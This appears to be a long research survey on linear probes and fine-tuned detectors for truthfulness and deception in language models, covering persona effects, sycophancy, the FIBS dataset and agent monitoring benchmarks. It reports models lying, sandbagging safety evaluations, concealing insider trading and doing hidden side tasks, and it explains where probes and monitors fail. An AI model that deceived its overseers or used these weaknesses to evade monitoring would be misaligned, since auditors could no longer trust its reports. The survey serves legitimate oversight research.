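In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions with different degrees of generality. Some work for many kinds of statement, some for a few, and some for only one. They tested this with five kinds of truth:

- definitional truths, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical facts about the world
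- logical truths
- fictional truths, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical judgements, in which a user describes an action and the assistant says whether it is wrong.

There were 4,000 ethical judgements and about 1,200 examples of each other kind. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote the non-ethical claims and false versions of them, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. Some false versions added "not", while others changed a quantity or substituted wrong information.

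They also built two datasets to separate factual truth from honesty. For the sycophantic lying dataset, they recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then asked the same questions again, adding a biography of a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. For the expectation-inverted dataset, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so true statements counted as lies.

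The main experiment applied logistic regression to layer 33 activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's answer. The table gives some of the results.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truths | Empirical truths | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truths | 0.60 |
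| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

Probes trained on any of the five kinds transferred well to the others, so a change of subject alone need not cause failure. Their AUROC of about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted dataset shows that they tracked neither factual truth alone nor the user's expectation fully. That dataset labels its true statements as lies, so a probe that tracked only factual truth would score near 0, and one that fully tracked the user's expectation would score near 1.

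#### Why joint training works

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists even when such single-dataset probes fail to find it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar pattern for correctness. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other collections. Training on several collections raised scores for Mistral-7B by 42 percentage points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions, but scores for the older GPT-2 models rose by at most about 5 points.

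A jointly trained probe may fail on a new kind of statement even if it does well on the kinds it was trained on. Suppose true and false facts differ only in the first entry of an activation, and honest and sycophantic answers only in the second. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) works on facts but is at chance on sycophancy, while a jointly trained probe with weights (1, 1, 0) can work on both. If honest and dishonest self-reports differ only in the third entry, the joint probe is at chance on them. The general probe in the experiment was trained on examples from every dataset on which it succeeded. It was also trained to classify false statements as honest in the expectation-inverted data, so its direction cannot represent factual truth alone.

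Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from a measure of similarity between two probes:

similarity(A, B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)].

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how their entries vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This correlation explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine of the angle between the probes explained 56%. The ordinary cosine weights all dimensions equally, including the thousands in which the activations hardly vary. To use the correlation, an auditor would still have to label self-reports, because the second probe has to be trained on labelled examples of them.

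#### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a model trained to predict text into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four non-ethical kinds of truth and tested them on sycophancy, using models from before and after post-training. The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in Llama-70B and from 0.74 to 0.59 in Llama-8B. The directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were also less similar after post-training.

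Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. The change might help explain why chat models flatter users more, though the comparison does not show that it causes the flattery. Post-training also shapes how an assistant describes itself, so it could separate self-reports from ordinary facts in a similar way, but the experiment did not test that.

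#### Evidence from erasing directions

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues removed them one at a time. They trained a probe on all the datasets, then removed its direction from every activation. For a direction v of length 1, this replaces an activation a with

a′ = a − (a·v)v.

The researchers trained another probe on what remained and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test about insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across the datasets. After removing the shared directions, they trained a probe on each dataset separately. Most of these probes did well on their own dataset but performed close to chance on the others. The activations therefore contained truth directions specific to particular datasets as well as general ones.

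A second method removed all the linear information that predicted one kind of truth, then retrained the probes. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked on their own data, but they transferred to some kinds and failed on others. This suggests that different groups of truths share different directions. So even if a probe transfers from geography to ethics, an auditor can't assume that it will also transfer to self-reports.

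Ying and colleagues also tested whether Llama-8B uses these directions when it answers questions. On 1,024 factual questions, they shifted its activations along each direction and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Specific directions raised this relative log-probability by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, which resemble the data behind many of the specific directions. Still, a probe may be able to read the general direction even though the model doesn't rely on it, which would make that direction weaker evidence of a belief.

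### Statements about the model in these tests

None of the datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* contains statements about the model's own goals, habits or states. Some ethical items use the first person, such as "I told the jury the correct information", but the "I" refers to a person in an invented situation. The tests by Bürger, Poulis, Bao, and Ichmoukhamedov and Martens don't cover such statements either. TruthfulQA has a few questions about whoever is answering, such as whether they are conscious, but the results above combine these with hundreds of other questions.

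A partial exception is the work of Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a factuality probe for Gemma 3 27B on yes-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" For each question q, they gave the model both possible answers and compared the probe's scores φ. Their margin adds up the differences:

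margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)].

A negative margin means the probe tends to score non-factual answers higher than factual ones. An early version of the probe reversed when a user told the model to give opposite answers because it was "opposite day". Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data for their later tests.

They then replayed a published conversation about a model's consciousness as if Gemma had taken part in it. The margin stayed roughly the same for the general questions but became negative for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). At first the probe scored denying such experiences as more factual than claiming them, and later it did the reverse. The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies, and when the replayed conversation was about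 chakras, centres of spiritual power in some traditions. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

These results show that a probe's classification of a model's statement about itself can reverse during a conversation, even when the probe has been trained to be more robust. They do not show how accurate the probe was on self-reports. The general questions mixed identity with science, and the "factual" answer about qualia was the researchers' judgement and could not be checked. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may adopt a role cued by the conversation. If so, the probe's reading could change without any change in the model's goals, so an auditor should repeat important questions in new conversations.

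A probe trained on facts could work on self-reports because some truth directions are general. But others are specific, so researchers have to test the probe on self-reports with known labels. They could start with checkable claims whose truth differs between models, such as "I can process images", before turning to claims about hidden goals.

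## Truth probes when the model speaks as a character

A language model can report on itself as many different characters. Its default is the helpful assistant, a role that developers train it to play. An Anthropic study, as reported by The Decoder, compared 275 roles in three models. The roles' activations differed mainly in how closely they resembled the assistant's, with tutors and evaluators close to it and ghosts and hermits at the far end. The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code but drifted away from it in conversations about AI consciousness. An auditor's questions about aims and inner states could cause a similar drift.

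When a model changes character, a truth probe's outputs should stay the same if the probe detects what the model itself represents as true, and change if it detects what is true from the character's point of view. Historical characters can help distinguish these possibilities because we know both the facts and roughly what people of the time believed.

### Characters from other eras

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, the researchers had another model write 120 false statements that the persona would have believed. One of Darwin's was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They also collected 120 false statements that the persona would have rejected, on matching topics. A probe that tracked only factual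 truth would score the two sets alike, whoever was speaking.

The researchers trained the probe on 1,600 plain factual statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B each persona in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model towards a written description of the character's outlook and then on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

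With the persona in place, they put each statement in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. Putting the statements in the model's own turn instead did not significantly change the results.

Every method shifted the probe's scores toward the character's beliefs to some extent. A system prompt raised the raw score for falsehoods the character would believe by 0.86 relative to the matched falsehoods, and fine-tuning on answers raised it by 0.93. Both differences were positive for all 15 personas. But the falsehoods the character would believe still scored well below true statements. On a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning on answers raised their score by only 0.05, to 0.43. The implied starting score of about 0.38 suggests that the probe also responds to how plausible a falsehood sounds.

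The researchers compared these personas with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They also tested the model's commitment to false claims. They presented a false claim as the model's own, challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model defended it. They used a separate question to check whether the model would reason from the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

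| Training | Shift in probe score for false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12, relative to matched falsehoods | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28, for claims denying atrocities or praising those responsible | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the emergent misalignment claims concern different subjects from the historical ones, and some, such as praise for dictators, are closer to value judgements than to facts. The ranking also depends on how the researchers score the shift. Open Character Training scored 0.56 on the raw gap between believed and rejected falsehoods, less than fine-tuning on answers. The behavioural results are better evidence that Open Character Training has a deeper effect. Models trained this way also denied modern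 truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

Training can also rotate the truth direction. The researchers fitted new probes to the changed models at layer 56 and measured the cosine between the new and old directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.58 after emergent misalignment, and averaged 0.82 after fine-tuning on answers and 0.40 after Open Character Training. Open Character Training had lowered the scores of modern truths that people in the persona's era rejected, but only the new probes detected this. Auditors should refit the probe for every model whose weights have changed, using ordinary facts, whose labels are easy to get.

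The probe was built from plain text, so the researchers also tested it on true and false statements in chat format. In Llama, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. In the second model, Qwen 3 8B, it was 0.99 at layer 24. Several of the paper's Llama results come from layer 30, including a control that replaced the character's biography with facts about other people. That control produced a gap of 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the right biography, so most of the effect did not seem to depend on the character. In Qwen, at a layer where the probe worked in chat format, the wrong biographies produced no gap on average, while the right ones produced a gap of 1.18. The evidence for a shift specific to the character is therefore better in Qwen, although two of its 15 personas showed the opposite effect.

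Llama can also represent what a character such as Darwin would say without representing it as true. A second probe, trained to distinguish falsehoods the character believed from those the character rejected, was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Falsehoods told in character are therefore doubtful examples of both sincere belief and lying.

### Whether the answer depends on the truth direction

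A probe's reading can move with a model's answer without having any part in producing it. Suppose a model answers "true" when

s = 0.2t + 1.8c

is positive, where t is the activation's position along the truth direction and c its position along some other direction. Without a persona, both are −1, so s is −2 and the model answers "false". A persona raises both to 1, so s is 2 and the answer becomes "true". A probe that reads t predicts the answer perfectly. But if a researcher removes the truth direction, which sets t to 0, the persona still moves s from −1.8 to 1.8. The removal takes away only 10% of the persona's effect, because most of it goes through c.

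Ghosh (2026) reported this kind of test in a November forum post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. He asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models judged 41% to 89% of the false claims people believed at that time to be true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%.

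He also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. An auditor who saw only that correlation might think the probe had found the belief behind the answer. The results were similar when models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning replaced the prompt.

These results are preliminary. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect occurs across models but less certain of the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes. Removing one set of directions can leave copies of the same information elsewhere, so the test does not rule out that the model used another representation of truth. A persona could also plausibly affect an answer without first changing what the model represents as true. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*,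 Poonia and Jain swapped activations to trace how an assigned persona changes a model's work on an objective task. They found that early layers turned the words describing the persona into richer representations, which attention in the middle layers then used to shape the output.

The forum post and the role-playing paper differ more in emphasis than in their findings. In both, the probe rated statements as more true when the character would believe them. The paper stresses how far most of these falsehoods remained from the "true" end of the scale, while Ghosh stresses how little this shift contributed to the answer. Both results give an auditor less reason to infer from a reading of "true" that the model has a belief that guides it.

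### Using characters to train better probes

Since a model's character affects its activations so much, some researchers have tried to use characters to find directions for deception. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, asked small Llama models to play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations from each role's answers into one vector and found the three directions along which these vectors varied most. They then trained deception probes on each answer's positions along those three directions instead of on its full activation.

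An ordinary probe has thousands of entries and at most 599 training examples, so it can easily learn quirks of one dataset. A probe with only three coordinates is less able to do so. On five deception datasets, the new probes did better than ordinary ones on most pairs where the training and test data came from different sets, but sometimes did worse when both came from the same set. Mahadik and Skapars tested only two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They found that the default assistant's vector lay close to those of the honest roles. That describes how the assistant usually answers, and an assistant with a hidden aim might look just as honest on most questions.

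In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four larger models using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that the models produced themselves. They added characters who know an answer but deny knowing it, along with honest counterparts, and subtracted the average honest vector from the average deceptive one. On Llama-3.3-70B, this persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 on datasets it was not fitted on, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. It also did better than ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma but failed on Qwen. Getting Qwen to stay in character more often did not solve the problem.

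The direction may not detect deception in particular. When Al Zami and colleagues left out the hardest dataset, a direction built from sycophantic and blunt roles, none of them deceptive, scored 0.936 on Llama, compared with 0.917 for the one built from deceptive roles. Adding the new roles to the original set helped no more than adding random roles sometimes did.

The omitted dataset is the most relevant one for self-reports. In it, models say whether they know the answers to hazardous questions, and a lie and an honest denial can both read "I do not know the answer." In Llama, a direction built only from the new roles flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was detecting denials whether or not they were honest. A fairer test compares only answers with the same wording, just as an auditor would have to distinguish true from false instances of "I have no hidden goals."

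Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction, the knowledge direction, which should show whether the model knows what it denies knowing. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denials into the model's reply after each. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of questions. The table compares it with the best persona direction on denials with matching wording. The last column gives the score that 97.5% of random directions stayed below.

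| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beat random directions on three models, though barely on Qwen. The test on Gemma included only 34 lies, too few to draw a conclusion. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so even the good scores could reflect the subject of a question as well as the model's knowledge. In models fine-tuned to hide that they know the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 on Llama, just above the random limit of 0.824, but 0.440 on Mistral.

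Neither direction is accurate enough to determine whether a particular answer is a lie. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each Llama dataset, the persona direction caught 47% of the lies on average and the knowledge direction caught 21%. However, adding the persona direction to Llama's activations in role-play scenarios did change the model's behaviour. It disclosed an unfavourable fact 20% of the time instead of 48%, while adding two random directions had no such effect. The altered answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner, so the direction may work by changing the speaking style. The test was small, with 27 scenarios and a single AI reader judging them.

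### A goal stated by the assistant

Whether "My goal is to help you" is true depends on whom "my" refers to. The historical experiments avoided this difficulty by ruling out the first person in the instructions for writing statements and by using facts that stay the same whichever character is speaking. The aether does not exist, whether the speaker is Darwin or a modern assistant. But "I sailed on the *Beagle*" is true of Darwin and false of the model playing him. Similarly, "My goal is to help you" may be true of the assistant as its developers describe it, even if training has given the model another aim that shows in its behaviour.

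A probe that scores the statement as true may be responding to the description of the character. Probes trained on plain facts can do this, since Ying and colleagues found that they also worked on fictional truths. The same ambiguity affects an assistant's claims about being conscious. Developers also train the assistant's character into the weights, so it is more like the personas from Open Character Training than like a Darwin who exists only in a prompt. The small shifts under prompting are therefore weak evidence that a probe can distinguish what the model believes from what is true of the assistant character.

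Al Zami and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a model switches to a character that lacks the relevant knowledge. The model could then deceive its user although no character it plays is lying. If the assistant character has no information about a hidden aim, a probe could classify its denial of that aim as sincere even though the model represents the aim when it acts.

An auditor can test whether a probe's result reflects the character or the model by asking about the same goal under several characters, and by using the model's name in place of "I". If the result changes with the character while the model keeps pursuing the same aim in its work, it at least partly reflects what is true of the character. A constant result is harder to interpret, because the probe could be responding to the assistant's description of itself, which may persist under every prompt. A constant result would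 be stronger evidence about the model's own goal if the model also acted on that goal in tasks where nobody had asked about goals.

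## Deception probes across kinds of lying

Most deception probes are trained on lies the model was instructed to tell. A false denial of a hidden aim can differ from these lies in subject, style and motive, and in whether the prompt explains why the model is lying. In studies that varied some of these factors, results ranged from almost perfect detection to probes that ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

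### The Goldowsky-Dill probes

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on two datasets. One contained the shortened factual sentences described earlier, which follow either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (known as sandbagging), or played a character with a reason to lie.

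The probes' AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, though Cooney and colleagues cite this result as at least 96%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the probes too weak to be a robust defence. In *Among Us* (2025), which studies a social deception game, probes trained with prompts telling the model to pretend to be dishonest had AUROCs above 0.95 on new kinds of data.

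Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce the high detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each response, then sets a threshold that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting the threshold produced the fall to 73.2% mentioned earlier, which applies only to the role-play test. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

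An invented example shows how pooling tokens can make a threshold too low. Suppose that of 100 ordinary responses, 98 have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have 10 tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 flags only 20 of the 9,820 tokens, or 0.2%, so it looks strict. But it flags two of the 100 responses, which is twice the intended rate of 1%. A threshold that is too low also catches more lies, so the detector looks better than it is.

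Cooney and colleagues also tested the probe on a wider range of instructed lies. They asked 31 models trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through direct instructions, pressure or role-play. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84, ranging from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B to 0.95 on several larger models, and tended to be higher for more capable models. A probe trained on one kind of instruction can therefore detect instructed lies with several motives, at least in answers to trivia questions.

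### How the training prompt affects what a probe detects

The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts matters more than any other choice in training these probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varying the prompts, factual sentences, tokens and layers. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the sentences and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

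They then wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and others that reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The table compares the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default prompts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.689 |
| Single probe with the best average on separate validation data | 0.721 |
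| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the test results | 0.797 |

The last row is an upper bound, because an auditor would have to choose a probe before knowing which answers were lies. Some of the gain may be luck, since the best of many probes on one test will usually score higher there than on new data. Targeted probes also often did better than the default in experiments with synthetic data, where Natarajan and colleagues knew the kind of deception in advance, so the gain isn't only luck.

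The largest improvement was on known facts from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked a question neutrally, to learn what it believes, and then pressured to say something else. The default probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697. On deliberate underperformance, prompts about concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. But on a game in which the model is openly told to lie, the default probe already scored 0.984.

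Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations choose probes to match the threats they expect. This is difficult when a model has a hidden goal, because the auditor does not know why the model would conceal it. Training on more varied prompts does not reliably solve the problem. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data and tested them on their own trivia lies, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

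Natarajan and colleagues think that the prompts teach probes to detect an intention to deceive. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Gemma 3 models factual questions under prompts that called for honest or false answers. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probe detected these examples as well as it detected actual false answers, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on the 4B model. It was therefore detecting the state that the deceptive prompt produced, whether or not the model went on to lie. That state could be an intention to deceive, but a simpler explanation is that it only reflects the instruction. A model that denies a hidden aim may have no such instruction in its prompt.

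### Changes of style and of the kind of lie

Kumar next collected honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and poetry. Probes trained on ordinary answers had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on other ordinary answers but did much worse on the new styles, and on the 27B model they did no better than chance. When he added four of the styles to the training data, the probes' average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The original probes had probably relied partly on differences in style between the honest and deceptive answers. Varied training data made those differences less useful, so the probes had to learn something that held across styles.

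The probes had more trouble when the kind of lie changed. Kumar trained separate probes on the instructed false answers, role-play and MASK. Each had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of lie it was trained on. The table shows their performance on the other kinds.

| Training lies | Test lies | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
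| Instructed | MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Instructed | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Role-play was the most useful training data, but its advantage on MASK disappeared in the larger models. A score such as 0.147 means the probe reversed, as Jayabahu's ally-only probes did. Kumar checked whether the probes failed because different kinds of lies were easiest to detect at different layers. Using the best layer for the test data did not improve transfer on average in the 12B and 27B models.

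He also argues that no single direction captures deception, because a probe limited to the direction in which activations varied most scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But that direction may not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. A full linear probe also uses a single direction, and it was almost perfect within each kind of lie. The poor transfer between kinds of lie is better evidence that different kinds have different directions.

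Transfer may also depend on how the lies in a dataset differ from the honest answers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated the training method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B and tested the probes on two datasets. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes the answer a lie. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on this dataset, though on a test of only 54 examples. In the role-play data, the prompt and question stay the same and only the answer changes, and the best probe scored 0.706.

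Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the probes did well on AI Liar because it resembles the data they were trained on, in which only the system prompt differs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe for a 70B model scored 0.964 on the same role-play data. Bajwa and Poesio think the larger model represents deception more clearly.

A denial of a hidden goal resembles neither dataset, since a lying model and an honest one may differ only in their training.

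### A competition to detect lies

In July 2026, nineteen teams entered Aletheia's Quest, a competition run by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric. The teams had to detect lies by models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 families, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. The organisers supplied three baseline probes, whose mean AUROCs ranged from 0.565 to 0.644. One probe scored 0.989 for Qwen on the first validation dataset, Iris, and 0.480 on the second, Notus.

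EleutherAI, whose team led for most of the competition, later tested five of its linear probes on a broader collection of datasets. All five did very well on some datasets, but each tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones on at least one unfamiliar dataset, by more than chance would explain. The team's final entry relied mostly on a separate language model that judged the conversations. It used a linear probe only when a conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. The entry had a mean AUROC of 0.945 with access to activations and other internal information, and 0.926 without it. These are validation scores, and the team had tuned its methods over many submissions.

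Much of the judge's success came from checking facts, which helps little with hidden goals. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the reply "I don't know". Judges could partly tell the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have guessed whether Gemma knew an answer from whether they knew it themselves. When the denials concerned the model itself and had no outside factual answer, the judges performed at chance.

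### Models fine-tuned to detect their own lies

Lie detectors that aren't linear probes can also transfer poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, an Anthropic study from August, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to read a conversation and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's own weights.

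The researchers collected lies in 12 settings. In some, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally. In others, they agreed with users' mistakes, denied abilities they had, or gave false explanations of their reasoning. The models produced these lies themselves, so poor transfer can't result from training a detector on text its model would never write.

Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on half the kinds of lie raised its AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, its AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than an untrained detector's. Neither training more nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

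The detectors transferred mainly between similar-looking settings. Training on one kind of claimed inability, involving ASCII text, also helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost always missed deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned surface features of each setting, such as agreement with the user, more than a general concept of deceit.

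Models of all sizes also detected lies better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when the question is about itself. But the prompts differed in more than wording. The simplest first-person prompt demanded a one-letter answer, while its third-person counterpart let the model explain its reasoning before giving a score. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning, so larger models are not limited to Gemma's weak results.

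Some of the supposed lies may not have been lies. In one setting, earlier examples marked the correct answers with a star, and the researchers then put a star on a wrong answer. The model often chose that answer and gave a plausible justification that did not mention the star. If the model had no access to the reason for its choice, the explanation was false but sincere, and training could not teach the model to report it as a lie. About 25% of all labels changed when GPT-5 checked them with full information about each case. Uncertain labels make it harder to tell whether a detector failed or the label was wrong.

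### A larger and more varied training set

The most successful recent probes come from *Telling FIBS* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI. They built a dataset, FIBS, of 163,016 conversations in 28 families, including ordinary chats, deception games, instructed lies and misreported tool results. The assistant's false statements contradict well-known facts or information given earlier in the conversation, so the same labels can be used for any competent model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

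About three quarters of the examples end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The dataset includes all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first answer and an honest or deceptive reply:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Lie |
| Deceptive | Yes | Lie |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

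To get these right, a probe has to combine whether the model said "Yes" with whether its first answer was false, because neither is enough alone. This removes a shortcut, much as Jayabahu's mixture of allies and rivals did.

The follow-up question also reduces the problem of shifting thresholds. The researchers fill in the model's reply once with "Yes" and once with "No", then take the difference between the two scores. If a new setting adds 2 to both scores, the difference stays the same. An auditor can calculate this difference for a single conversation, without labelled examples from the new setting. A shift that affects only one of the two replies still changes the difference.

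#### Tests on agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some were also told to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored prewritten replies with the probes. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

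The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's relevant steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. But the researchers set each threshold using the test data, so an auditor in a new setting might not get the same error rate.

The agents' system prompts contained the instructions for the side task, and the monitors could not see them. The probes read activations from a model that had processed those instructions, so they could in principle have detected the instructions instead of the lie. The test limits this possibility by counting the steps an agent took before starting the side task as negative examples. The instructions were already in the prompt during those steps, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged those steps too.

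The probes also worked on falsehoods that models told without being instructed to lie. Models developed in China often repeat their government's position on politically sensitive questions, and the researchers compared these models' most deceptive answers with their most truthful ones. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the true and false answers were worded differently, which makes this test easier than telling a true denial from an identically worded false one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried the harder comparison on models trained to have hidden goals.

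### Why some detectors transfer and others do not

Model size explains some of the differences between these studies. The same kind of probe did much better on role-play in a 70-billion-parameter model than in an 8-billion-parameter one, and the FIBS probes were much weaker on the smallest model of each family. But probes can fail to transfer even in larger models. Kumar's probes for the 27B model failed on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, and Ying and colleagues' truth probes were close to chance on sycophantic lies in Llama-3.3-70B.

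More complex probes did not consistently do much better than simple ones. On most of the larger models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, averages of simple linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of probes that combined information across many tokens and layers. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 on SHADE-Arena and the more complex ones scored 0.98.

The amount of training data had a clearer effect. The FIBS probes kept improving as the training data grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, with all 28 families included at every size. Hopkins and colleagues trained on about 5,000 examples per run and found no benefit from combining datasets. Their detectors were fine-tuned models, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that adding a few more kinds of lie may not be enough. Variety seems to help when it makes a shortcut unreliable,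 as Kumar's additional styles and the four combinations in FIBS do.

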